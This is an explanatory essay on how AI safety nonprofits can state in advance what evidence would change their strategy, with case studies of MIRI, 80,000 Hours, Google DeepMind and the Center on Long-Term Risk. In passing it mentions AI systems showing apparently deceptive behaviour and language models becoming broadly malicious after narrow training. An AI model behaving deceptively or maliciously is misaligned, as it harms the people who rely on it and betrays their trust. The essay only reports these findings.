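# How AI Safety Organizations Can State in Advance What Evidence Would Change Their Strategy

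## What it means to commit a strategy to evidence in advance

AI safety organizations, mostly nonprofits, try to lower the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. They have to choose what to work on before anyone knows how fast AI will improve, whether a given research method can succeed, or what governments will do. Committing a strategy to evidence in advance, or pre-specification, means writing down, before the answers are known, which observation would make the organization change its strategy and what it would then do.

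Scientists do something similar when they register a study's plan before seeing its data, as do AI developers when they announce which model abilities would require them to add safeguards. Applying the idea to an organization's own strategy raises the questions of how to do it well and whether there is any evidence that it works. Doing it well involves choosing which claims to use, what to watch, where to set the thresholds, and who judges the results. Evidence matters because a group could go through the whole exercise and still make the same decisions it would have made anyway.

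### Whose strategies, and what they rest on

For a research institute, a strategy is a choice of problems and methods. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, mostly builds tests for dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as the ability to automate AI research. Much of the tests' value depends on making them hard enough for a model to fail, because failure supports the conclusion that the model is not yet dangerous. In early 2025, METR's policy director, Painter, already saw that this was becoming difficult. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes research tasks designed to take an expert eight hours, on which models did about as well as the experts did in their first two hours. Painter expected the argument from failure to get harder to make for almost every danger.

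A funder's strategy is how it divides its money. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, funds technical research, policy work and the training of new people for the field. Any split among them implies a view about where the next dollar does the most good.

In April 2025, the career advice organization 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Its main reason was that it thought AGI could plausibly arrive within about a decade.

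A campaign group has a demand and a way of pressing for it. PauseAI, a grassroots group that started in 2023, demands an international halt to the training of the most powerful systems. Other campaigners want a conditional agreement. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls on the most powerful nations to agree on measures that would take effect once AI systems show certain red-line abilities. Which demand is better depends partly on whether governments would really stop at the red line. Even the conditional treaty would bind only governments, and it leaves open what the campaigners would do if no government had signed after three years.

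### The four parts of a pre-specified change

A decision guide from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommends thinking ahead about what could warrant changing a decision, so that those reasons are easier to recognize and act on. A plan that a group can hold itself to must be more specific and needs four parts: a claim, an observation, a threshold with a date, and a response.

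Take an invented funder that pays for a fellowship. Each year it prepares fifty people for government jobs on AI. Before the next class starts, the staff write this:

| Part | What the funder writes down |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Governments want more AI specialists than they can find, so they will hire people with this training. |
| Observation | How many of the fifty fellows who finish in June 2027 hold a government job on AI a year later, according to an outside survey firm. |
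| Threshold and date | Fewer than 15 of the fifty on 30 June 2028. |
| Response | The funder admits no class in autumn 2028 and offers the money to technical research groups. |

The second and third rows together make a *trigger*, which is an observation with a stated measure, threshold, source and date that sets off a stated response. The response can be anything from a formal review to closing a programme. Most plans also need an *adjudicator*, the person or panel who decides whether the organization has met the trigger. Someone will have to decide whether the fellow with a six-month contract at a parliamentary library counts, and it is better to choose that person before the count stands at 14.

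The claim, threshold, date and response each serve a different purpose. Without a threshold, the staff can describe 14 placements as "a promising start in a difficult hiring year". Without a date, they can keep saying that the jobs are about to appear. Without a planned response, they have to meet and argue about the fellowship from scratch, with its director in the room and a class of applicants waiting. They also need the claim, which a busy group might think it could skip, to interpret the number. If a government-wide hiring freeze explains the 14 placements, the staff need to know whether their claim was about this year's vacancies or about lasting demand.

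The announcement by 80,000 Hours makes a claim and includes a section on what would cause a change of approach, but it stops short of committing the strategy to evidence in advance. The section says the organization plans to identify signs that the strategy is going in the wrong direction, such as new information about the likely trajectory of AI or about its own ability to have an impact. These are topics on which evidence might emerge, but they don't tell readers or staff what specific news would count.

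### Crux, credence, odds

The claim in the first row should be a *crux*: a claim such that changing one's mind about it would change one's mind about the decision. The word comes from a technique for productive disagreement taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organization in California. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, gives the example of somebody who favours school dress codes because they reduce distraction and soften class differences. Show that person good evidence that dress codes do neither, and one of two things happens. Either the support for dress codes goes, or the person discovers some other reason that they had never stated. The same can happen to the funder. If the staff would keep the fellowship going after a year of poor placements, perhaps because they value the network it creates, then government hiring was never the crux, and they have learned this cheaply.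 (Sabien says plainly that the technique has not had formal study, so it is a useful way of talking more than a proven method.)

A *credence* is the probability that a person or group gives to a claim. It helps to state credences as numbers because people can agree on a phrase while meaning different probabilities by it. Sabien retells a story about Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst of the 1950s, whose team had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report. When Kent asked what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. An organization can also state its credence only partly. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours explain that their page referred to "AGI by 2030" until January 2026 and now refers to the next decade, because they have come to think AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though they don't give either period a majority of their credence. Their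 credence in AGI by 2030 is therefore below one half, but they don't state in the footnote how far below it is, or how low it would have to fall before their strategy changed.

That second number is called the *switching threshold*, the credence in a crux at which another strategy becomes the better choice. It differs from the threshold in the table, which applies to a count of jobs.

*Odds* are another way of writing a credence: the probability that the claim is true set against the probability that it is false. A credence of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. They are worth the trouble because they make it easy to work out what a piece of evidence should do. Suppose the funder's staff start at 70%, and their switching threshold is 40%. They judge that if governments really are short of specialists, there is a 10% chance of fewer than 15 placements, and if governments are not, a 60% chance. Dividing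 the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, how probable an observation is if the claim is true compared with how probable it is if the claim is false. Here it is 1/6. The new odds are the old odds times this ratio:

7/3 × 1/6 = 7/18

That is a credence of 28%, well under the switching threshold, so the response in the table fits what the staff believe. Fifteen placements or more would raise their credence to 84%. Had they started at 95%, though, the bad result would have left them at 76%, and closing the fellowship would have contradicted their stated beliefs. A group would much rather find such a contradiction before it publishes the plan. The same calculations give a rough idea of the *value of information*, which is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to change a credence or a decision. The survey can change the decision if staff start at 70%, but not if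 they start at 95%.

### Pre-registration

The scientific model for this kind of commitment is *pre-registration*, which means publishing or depositing a study's hypotheses and analysis plan before anyone sees the data. *The Preregistration Revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2017) explains its purpose by distinguishing prediction, where new data could prove an idea wrong, from postdiction, where the researcher makes up an idea to explain data they already have. Both are useful, but passing off a postdiction as a prediction is a problem because the same data cannot both suggest an idea and test it. A dated plan in a public registry lets other people tell the two apart.

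The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that runs one of the main registries, suggests that researchers write IF-THEN rules for foreseeable complications, such as a second statistical test to use if the data violate the assumptions of the first. It also allows plans to change, calling a preregistration "a plan, not a prison", but asks researchers to document the changes. The equivalent for a strategy is a *deviation log*, a dated record of every change to the plan, with the reason. A pre-specified strategy differs from a pre-registered study in the last row of the table, because it has to end in someone acting differently rather than in a finding.

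### What happens to a group that decides afterwards

Psychologists have found at least two reasons to distrust working without such a plan, though many sensible people run organizations this way. They watch events with an open mind and work out at the time what those events mean.

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) illustrate it with a voter who gave Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the presidency in August 2008 and, after his victory, felt sure the chance had been at least 80%. They separate the bias into three layers: people misremember what they said, come to think the outcome had to happen, and conclude that they personally saw it coming. A good story makes the bias worse, which is a problem for nonprofits because their annual reviews and grant applications consist largely of good stories.

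Hindsight bias can be large even when people have their own time and money at stake. *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity* (Cassar and Craig, 2009) used a panel survey that asked people trying to start a business how likely they were to succeed. It compared those answers with what 198 of them, after giving up, remembered thinking their chances were when they first got involved. The remembered figure was on average 18.5 percentage points lower than the recorded one. Some of that large gap may have another cause, because the two questions did not refer to exactly the same moment. Founders who remember being doubtful don't learn that they were overconfident, so they go into the next venture with the same optimism. The director of a failed research programme could easily make the same mistake.

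According to Roese and Vohs, hindsight is still a good guide to what to do next, but a poor guide to how good an earlier decision was. A safety group needs to judge both, and to judge its earlier decisions it needs a record of what it believed at the time.

Without a record made at the time, nobody can check what conditions people would have set in advance. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should pause now because AI has met, or nearly met, conditions for a pause that somebody might have written in 2020, such as an AI system showing what looks like deceptive behaviour. Perhaps people in 2020 would have written exactly that, but the author chose the conditions already knowing how the systems turned out. Somebody with the opposite view could just as easily imagine a 2020 list that nothing has yet met.

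The other reason is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in a way that favors the conclusion one wants. Nosek and colleagues describe a researcher who predicts vaguely that a treatment "will improve health", measures five outcomes, finds that one improved, and decides that this one was the most relevant all along. The researcher can do this without being dishonest. Staff at a safety organization have salaries, reputations and friendships that depend on the current strategy, and their predictions are often vaguer than the medical one. A campaign group that has warned of AI accidents, for example, could take a serious accident as evidence that it was right, or the absence of one as evidence that its warnings are working, and carry on in either case. Each reading is reasonable on its own, but if the group would accept both, no number of accidents could change its strategy.

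Writing things down does not cure all of this. In *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) asked 351 scientists presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed in retrospect. According to Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, the answers had no relation to whether the scientists had preregistered (a correlation of −.01). So a written plan may do little about the feeling of having known, but it lets a colleague check the record when somebody says "we always thought fifteen placements would be a triumph".

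### How this differs from a developer's capability thresholds

AI developers make a similar kind of promise, called an *if-then commitment*. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) defines it as a promise that if a model has some dangerous capability, such as coaching a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, certain protections must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if they are not. The developer can test its own model as often as it likes. A safety group's trigger redirects its staff, money or demands, and the evidence usually comes from somebody else, such as a company's release, a legislature's vote or another laboratory's result. The developers' experience is still a warning, because even with the model in hand they have found it hard to say when they have crossed a line. Anthropic (2026) reported, on rewriting its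 policy that February, that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Within weeks the company had to reword another threshold, about AI doubling the pace of progress, because readers could take it to mean either the progress of AI or the productivity of researchers, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The February rewrite also dropped the company's pledge to pause, partly on the reasoning that unilateral promises made little sense while competitors pressed ahead, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A funder could not give that reason for breaking a commitment to close a fellowship, because closing it would not put the funder behind in a race.

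## How safety organizations have changed strategy so far

Safety organizations change strategy, sometimes drastically, and usually explain why publicly afterward. Organizations that published the conditions for a change beforehand are much harder to find. None of the groups below seems to have done so, although they include some of the more self-critical in the field. Their posts still show what changed their minds, roughly how long it took, and, in a few cases, what a criterion written beforehand would have settled.

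### MIRI's research push of 2017

By its own account in January 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has had about six strategies since 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders started the institute to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The assumption was a clear example of a crux, because the whole strategy depended on it and was almost reversed after Yudkowsky rejected it.

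Later changes were less clear-cut. The institute spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities interested in clear thinking and in risks to humanity's survival. From 2013 it concentrated on Agent Foundations, a mathematical research programme about systems that must reason about a world they are part of. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) told donors that it was starting to explore new directions alongside that programme because its view of the strategic situation had changed.

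Nate Soares, then the executive director, described the new work in MIRI's *2018 update* (2018). Nearly all modern AI learns by gradient descent, which adjusts a model in many small steps and leaves its makers unsure what they have built. MIRI's researchers wanted an alternative foundation for AI that people could understand and align from the start. They also hoped to find parts of thinking that could be made transparent, and to run experiments on some of the deeper alignment problems. Much of the work involved writing software to test their intuitions.

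MIRI's aim was what it called deconfusion, which Soares explained as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". It is hard to set a threshold for this. Soares conceded that, for the time being, people would have to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Many at MIRI nonetheless saw it as practical, because they had "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress". MIRI didn't describe those feats in the update, and it also withheld the technical details under a new policy of not disclosing research by default.

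Soares did offer donors a reason for optimism: promising new lines of inquiry kept opening up, and "none of us expect this research to die soon". This is weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio that can't be far from 1, because both good research programmes and many bad ones keep producing exciting new questions. A dated list of the feats would have been more informative.

For the next two years, the public record mostly shows how MIRI's staff felt about their progress. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes 2018 as a great year in which research had "continued apace". By December 2019, the staff were reporting steady progress but were disappointed with the concrete results so far.

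A year later, in the year-end statement from MIRI (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", by which he meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in it to keep their main efforts there. Part of the reason was that they felt they were moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive and how hard they thought alignment was. Some of the staff left, some moved to other experiments, and some stayed to try to rescue the work, since many of them (Soares included) still had some hope in the underlying theory.

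In the terms of the previous section, a credence had fallen below a switching threshold, but the public never saw either number. Slow research or a nearer deadline could have lowered the credence, and the statement doesn't distinguish between them. In its newsletter, MIRI said more simply that there had been less concrete progress than the staff had expected. It would be interesting to know whether anybody had written down that expectation in 2018.

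The timing of MIRI's decision to turn away from its 2017 research seems to have depended partly on chance. When the pandemic began, MIRI moved many of its researchers to the countryside, where several of them lived and worked together. According to the same year-end statement, they got feedback faster and put more effort into experiments bearing on their cruxes. The decision was the biggest change to come out of this. If the researchers had stayed in their Berkeley office, they might have continued the 2017 research for another year.

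### What an outsider can check

Because MIRI did not publish the research, outsiders cannot judge whether the verdict was right. Soares did not know whether the project had failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject, or a flaw in the theory. The cause matters to anyone else considering a search for an alternative to gradient descent, because poor execution would be a reason for a better-equipped group to try again and a flawed theory would be a reason not to.

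An outsider also cannot tell whether the verdict came at the right time. The posts from 2018 to 2020 could have come from honest people who became less hopeful as results came in, or from people who took two years to admit what the results already showed. Asking the researchers now would not help much, because people remember their earlier expectations poorly.

Between 2019 and 2024, MIRI's yearly spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest, and fell to $5.4 million in 2022, after it had scaled back (MIRI, 2025). Its leaders clearly acted on what they said. They also announced an embarrassing result that nobody outside could have discovered, and they held no formal fundraiser that winter, partly because they had no settled plan to show donors (they had also already raised more than $6 million that year). This is good evidence that they had really lost hope, but little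 evidence about whether they were right to.

An organization can keep a project secret and still say publicly what would make it reconsider the project. MIRI could have announced in 2018 that it expected to have a program by the end of 2019 that performed a named task, and that it would reconsider the project if it didn't. This would have revealed very little about how the program worked, and donors could have asked to see the program in December 2019.

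### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI took more than two years to find its next strategy. In 2021 and 2022 the staff looked for better plans, supported the old research programmes on a smaller scale, and argued with others in the field about how bad the situation was. Its newsletter stopped in July 2022 and resumed only after MIRI announced a new direction.

MIRI shifted to policy and public communication during 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. In the announcement, Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, wrote that MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Until recently, its staff had placed more hope in a technical solution than in such an agreement. That had reversed because they had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and more hopeful that people would listen.

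Bourgon wrote that, at the start of 2023, MIRI would not have predicted how much interest the risks of AI would attract that year. In March, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in a *TIME* article that was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Leading AI scientists and the heads of the main AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended a forum at the US Senate, the majority leader opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday was.

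Such a remark amounts to a rough likelihood ratio, since it implies that these events were improbable under the institute's old view of the public. It would be more convincing if MIRI had recorded that view in January 2023, for example as a probability that senators would discuss extinction within the year. Without such a record, readers have to trust the staff's memory of how surprised they were.

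It is less clear what would make MIRI change strategy again. Bourgon argued for staying flexible and gave conditions for ending a halt, but none for ending the policy work. Bourgon also wrote that policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us" and that every other plan the institute knew of seemed even less likely to. On that view, three years without a treaty would not be a reason to stop, because the staff expected as much when they began. Only a better alternative could make them switch. A useful criterion would therefore have to specify that alternative, for example by describing a result in alignment research that would make MIRI put research first again.

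In a footnote to the announcement, one staff member disagreed, saying they thought MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term was research, particularly technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards. They also expected more from persuading decision makers at AI companies than from "substantial regulatory success" in the next one to three years. This is the closest the announcement comes to a dated test of the new strategy. The three years end in January 2027, and MIRI could usefully check the prediction then, though "substantial" is vague.

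MIRI's spending now reflects its strategy. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. Most of the research is now on governance, with only a small amount of technical alignment work remaining. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI reported that their interviews had received millions of views and that members of Congress had said the book affected their thinking. It also acknowledged that media coverage was not the goal and that it was too early to judge the book's effect with confidence. In 2026 it wanted to hire someone to measure which messages and arguments work. Before that person starts, it is hard to see how MIRI could have set a sensible threshold for its communications. Its 2026 output includes AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and a memo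 that MIRI says collects evidence that China is willing to cooperate on AI.

MIRI set one target with a number and a date. In late 2025 it tried to raise $6 million by 31 December, in its first fundraiser for six years. The staff said the outcome would be especially important for their plans because they did not know how many past donors would support communications and governance work. They raised $3.4 million, or 57% of the target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that 155 returning donors gave 62% of the money from individuals. The staff expected to spend much of 2026 on more fundraising, until Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million.

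This target has most of the parts of a trigger: a measure, a threshold, a date and an obvious source for the figure. It lacks a response, because MIRI had not said which plans it would drop at $3.4 million. It also tested whether donors liked the strategy, not whether governments were moving toward a halt.

### 80,000 Hours and the date of AGI

80,000 Hours came closer to a written commitment, since it promised in its spring 2025 announcement to work out which signs would count against the new strategy. In the comments on a forum version of the announcement, one reader, untanglerfish, urged it to commit publicly to a specific condition for going back. Another worried that a career service covering many causes, with thirteen years of refinement and reputation, would be hard to replace. A staff member (80,000 Hours, 2025) replied that the group would assess its performance, any unexpected downsides,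 and whether developments in the world matched its expectations, but did not say what those expectations were.

More than a year and a half later, 80,000 Hours does not seem to have published the signs. It left future plans out of its September 2025 review for brevity (80,000 Hours, 2025). Its *Half-year update* for late 2025 covers hiring, team targets and a forthcoming book. The best place for the signs would have been the general strategy document of May 2026, but there 80,000 Hours (2026) wrote only that its strategy would change if it no longer thought that making advanced AI go well was the world's most pressing problem. That is a fair crux, but 80,000 Hours did not state what observation would change its view. None of the posts published under its team byline up to November 2026 has a title that suggests a list of signs, though the staff may have one internally.

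Meanwhile, the group's premise changed from AGI by 2030 to AGI within the next decade. Its May 2026 strategy document uses a later date, stating that AI that can do most economically valuable thinking is likely to exist by 2040, and potentially much sooner. The group explains in a footnote that this is not necessarily its current view, because it chose a conservative date to keep the document from becoming outdated. The strategy did not change. If anything, the group became more committed to it, since it had grown to 50 staff by early 2026, and each person hired to work on AI makes it harder to return to the old range of causes.

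This probably doesn't mean that the group ignored its own evidence. It had only ever called AGI by 2030 plausible, and it still does. It had ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, when hardly anybody was talking about 2030. Another of its reasons was that governments had not yet settled their laws on AI, so there was still time to influence them, and this reason is about as strong if AGI comes in 2034. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the organization's podcast, made a similar argument in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, an episode recorded in January 2026, saying that ten years isn't a comfortable amount of time to prepare either.

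The group's strategy, then, most likely depended on AGI arriving before some date later than 2030, perhaps 2040 or 2050, but the announcement didn't give that date. As a result, some readers assumed that the strategy depended on AGI by 2030, and people could suspect the group of softening its premise to keep its conclusion. The group could have prevented both problems with one sentence in March 2025 saying how late AGI would have to be before the old strategy looked better.

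The group deserves some credit for how it made the edit. Its footnote about the new wording is in effect a one-entry deviation log, and the forum version keeps the original text, so anyone can compare the two.

Beliefs about timelines more visibly affected a smaller decision at 80,000 Hours. In January 2021 it paused its programme for finding candidates for employers because early data suggested that the programme was less cost-effective than one-on-one advice. It restarted the programme in 2023, partly because it thought transformative AI was more likely to come soon, which favoured work that produces results quickly. There were also more suitable jobs by then, and the organization knew more people who could fill them. By September 2025 the team had carried out 491 searches and knew of 24 placements it had influenced. Decisions that depend on the same claim can have different switching thresholds.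 If timelines lengthened a lot, this programme ought to lose some of its appeal well before the organization as a whole stopped prioritizing AI.

Anyone tempted to tie a strategy directly to forecasts should look at how they moved over these eighteen months. During 2025 the forecast on Metaculus, a prediction website, for the arrival of strong AGI went from July 2031 to November 2033. A career adviser who had promised to reconsider once that forecast passed the middle of 2033 would have had to start around New Year. By July, according to Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the evidence of the year so far had brought Wiblin's own expectations about a year closer again. (These are personal views, and 80,000 Hours has not adopted them as its own.)

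Wiblin's forecasts also show that a forecaster can make the direction and size of a change of mind clear without giving percentages. In January, Wiblin would have been "pretty shocked" by fully automated AI research in 2027, found it imaginable in 2028, and thought it began to look plausible in 2029 or 2030. In July, Wiblin would have been shocked by it in 2026, found it imaginable in 2027, and thought it began to look plausible in 2028.

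80,000 Hours most clearly linked a decision to a measurement in its advertising. Over two and a half years it spent $4.8 million on social media ads and sponsored YouTube videos, and it reported that the results had on average met or exceeded its expectations. Then an analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the ads were not attracting especially promising users "as cost effectively as we would like". In response, the group cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million. This decision took months, while MIRI's took years. Advertising produces figures quickly, and people's views about humanity's future do not depend on them. But 80,000 Hours did not publish the cost per promising user it would have accepted, even though this measure mattered more than the one on which the ads had met or exceeded expectations.

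### A test at Google DeepMind and a refocus at the Center on Long-Term Risk

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders because of a test result. These tools break down the activity inside an AI model into a large number of separate features, ideally ones that people can recognize as concepts. Many researchers had put their hopes in sparse autoencoders for a couple of years. The team belongs to an AI developer, not a nonprofit, but the decision was about its own research strategy.

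Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explained the decision in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025). They had picked a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. They compared detectors built from the autoencoders' features with a linear probe, a much simpler detector trained directly on the model's internal activity. The probe did better, most importantly on the unfamiliar requests. The team kept sparse autoencoders as one tool among others and moved its main effort elsewhere.

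This test was strong because it compared the autoencoders with a rival method. If the autoencoders really captured the concepts a model uses, they should have had an advantage on unfamiliar requests, so the result could have gone either way and would have been informative in both cases. Outsiders can dispute the choice of task or try another one, which they can't do with MIRI's unpublished research. But they can't check whether the team had agreed in advance how far behind the autoencoders would have to fall to justify its decision, because it published the test and the decision together.

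The Center on Long-Term Risk, a small nonprofit, changed focus in the same year for a mixture of reasons. It works on s-risks, or risks of suffering on an enormous scale, particularly from conflict between powerful AI systems. In its account of 2025, it described two narrower research agendas (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025). The first is about how language models take on malicious personas. The Center's researchers had helped to discover that a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can become malicious much more generally, and larger laboratories had followed up the finding. The second is about ways to get AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off.

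So one of the agendas grew out of a research result, but the organization was also losing people. Its executive director stepped down in January, one of the two successors left in August, and departures forced it to cut back on community building. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the new focus came from evidence and how much from who was still there. This is probably common in small organizations, and a written criterion would help separate the two causes.

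The group plans something close to pre-specification for 2026. It intends to monitor "which real-world developments would signal readiness for intervention", and to study how its own proposals could backfire. Such developments would be triggers for starting an intervention, not the triggers for stopping that MIRI and 80,000 Hours lack. The account does not name the developments, and much of the underlying research is not public.

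### The cases compared

The table covers only what the organizations made public, so an organization with no published criterion may still have had one. Staff may have agreed on it in a meeting or kept it in a private document. Soares's remark about short-term feats suggests that MIRI had something of the kind in 2018.

| Change | Main reason given | Criterion published beforehand? | How long it took |
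| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI gives up its 2017 research push as its main effort (December 2020) | Progress too slow, given how soon AGI might come | No, though staff mentioned having internal signs of progress | Over three years from the start, and one year from the first public disappointment |
| MIRI puts policy and communications first (2023, announced January 2024) | Less hope in technical work, and a more receptive public | No | Between two and three years from the 2020 verdict |
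| 80,000 Hours concentrates on AGI (spring 2025) | AGI plausible by 2030, with laws and norms still open to influence | No, and the promised signs for a further change do not seem to have appeared | Nine years after it first ranked AI as the top problem |
| 80,000 Hours cuts paid marketing (2025) | Ads not cost-effective enough at reaching promising users | No | A few months from the analysis, after two and a half years of spending |
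| Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives sparse autoencoders lower priority (March 2025) | A simpler method did better on a practical task | None known | Unclear, as the team announced the result and the decision together |
| Center on Long-Term Risk narrows its research (2025) | Findings about malicious personas, and the promise of safer bargaining | No | Within a year, during two changes of leadership |

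## Find the claims the strategy depends on

A group might keep its strategy even if it gave up the claim it talks about most, such as AGI by 2030 for 80,000 Hours. Two procedures help find the claims the strategy does depend on. Double crux starts from a disagreement between two people, and assumption-based planning starts from a written plan. The group can then work out how far its credence in such a claim would have to fall before another strategy became the better choice.

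### Double crux

Double crux needs two people who disagree about some statement A, such as "we should admit another class". They look for a second statement, B, that they also disagree about and that would settle A for both of them. The person who believes A would give it up if B were false, and the other would accept A if B were true.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches this as a series of steps. Suppose the director of the invented fellowship wants to admit another class and the funder's head of research doesn't.

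1. They turn the disagreement into a choice between actions. "Policy matters more than research" is too vague, so they argue about whether the next $2 million should pay for a class or for technical grants.
2. Each of them writes down, alone, what would change their mind. Working alone keeps one person's list from shaping the other's.
3. They compare lists. Both have written something about whether governments will hire the fellows, so this is a candidate for B.
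4. They imagine learning the answer. The head of research pictures a survey in which 45 of the fifty fellows have government jobs, and notices that they still wouldn't want to pay for the class, because they doubt that junior officials influence anything. Hiring was the director's crux but not theirs.
5. They start again with a new candidate, perhaps whether officials in such jobs affect decisions about AI within three years, and continue until they reach something they can look up or test.

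The fourth step is the most useful for a group that wants to commit in advance. Without it, the funder would have paid for a survey, and a good result would not have changed the head of research's mind.

The two don't have to agree about B. Sabien considers them successful once they accept the same if-then statements, for example that the class should go ahead if officials like these influence decisions and should not if they don't. Two people who assign B very different probabilities can then sign the same plan and wait for the evidence.

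Sometimes neither person has a single crux. CFAR gives the example of a person with eight reasons, any five of which would be enough, and advises saying so and carrying on. A group in this position can't rely on one observation to change its strategy. It would need a rule based on how many reasons have failed, such as a review once four of the eight no longer hold.

One reader of Sabien's chapter complained that the technique sends people looking for answers in their own heads. The reader had watched people try to settle a question much like whether a surgeon was cutting correctly, without any of them opening a medical textbook. Two staff members could easily spend an afternoon on government hiring in the same way, when they would learn more by calling someone who hires for a ministry.

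Double crux is also harder for safety groups because their staff mostly agree with the strategy, which is often why they joined. It works best there when someone really disagrees, like the MIRI staff member who used a footnote to argue for research over policy. It also takes time and some goodwill, so it is a poor choice in the week before a grant deadline.

### Assumption-based planning

If everyone in the office supports the plan, the group can question the plan itself. RAND, a nonprofit research institute, developed a method for this around 1990, when the US Army was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead while the Soviet Union was collapsing. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides the method into five steps: list the important assumptions, find the vulnerable ones, and then define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions for those.

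An assumption is important, or "load-bearing" in later versions, if the plan would have to change significantly if the assumption turned out to be false. This is nearly the definition of a crux. The Army's assumption that its long-range weapons would work was load-bearing. The Army also assumed that it would fight alongside other countries' forces, and had spent a lot of money preparing to, but this assumption was not load-bearing because its operations would have stayed the same if it had fought alone.

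Unwritten assumptions are the hardest to find. Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for them in the plan's choices. "We will stress offensive operations" implies something about the world, because an army could reasonably choose otherwise, but "we will produce the highest quality soldiers" implies almost nothing. Similarly, a safety institute's promise to do rigorous research reveals little about its assumptions, while a decision to spend nothing on lobbying depends on several beliefs about governments.

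In the second step, the group asks whether any plausible event could make the assumption false within the period it is planning for. To think of such events, RAND's team told sixteen experts to imagine they had slept for 30 years and had to guess what the Army now did. Before guessing, each could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world. Their questions showed which changes they thought were possible and important. The team had started with 23 assumptions, eight of them unstated, and took four forward as vulnerable.

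A safety group could do this in an afternoon by imagining that it has just woken from a three-year sleep. It should invite outsiders, because Dewar and colleagues found that knowledge of the organization was crucial for listing its assumptions but almost a handicap for imagining how they might fail.

A *signpost* is an event or threshold that shows an assumption is becoming weaker. A *shaping action* tries to keep the assumption true, and a *hedging action* prepares for its failure. Dewar, in *Assumption-Based Planning*, a later book of the same name, explains the difference with an unreliable car: taking it to the garage before a dinner date is shaping, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is hedging. The fellowship's funder might write down the following:

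| Assumption | What could break it by 2028 | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Governments want more AI specialists than they can find | A hiring freeze | Ministries advertise fewer posts on AI | Pay for trial placements that ministries can make permanent | Teach skills that research groups also need |
| Ministries still need junior analysts | AI systems write most of the briefings | Ministries close their entry-level schemes | None that the funder can afford | Recruit people with enough experience for senior posts |

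A signpost is a cue for the group to pay attention. Unlike a trigger, it doesn't have to include a date or a promised response, so the group has to add those.

Dewar and colleagues also offer a test for whether an action can wait. If a signpost would give enough warning to complete the action, the group can wait for the signpost. If no warning is likely, it can still wait, provided the action is quick enough to help after the assumption has failed. Otherwise it should consider acting now. A government can announce a hiring freeze in a day, but redesigning a course takes months, so the funder should start teaching the broader skills before there is any sign of a freeze.

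A hedge can also make the original strategy more likely to fail. For example, a funder that publicly discusses other uses for the fellowship's money may put off the applicants it needs.

The method suits long-range plans made by an organization's leaders in uncertain times. It also needs a plan that reflects hard choices. When RAND's team tried it on a list of everything the Army would buy with an unlimited budget, the results were poor because the list covered almost any future. Many safety groups publish strategies with the same weakness. They promise research, policy work and outreach without saying which they would cut first in a bad year. An organization's budget is often a better place to start looking for the claims its strategy depends on than its mission statement.

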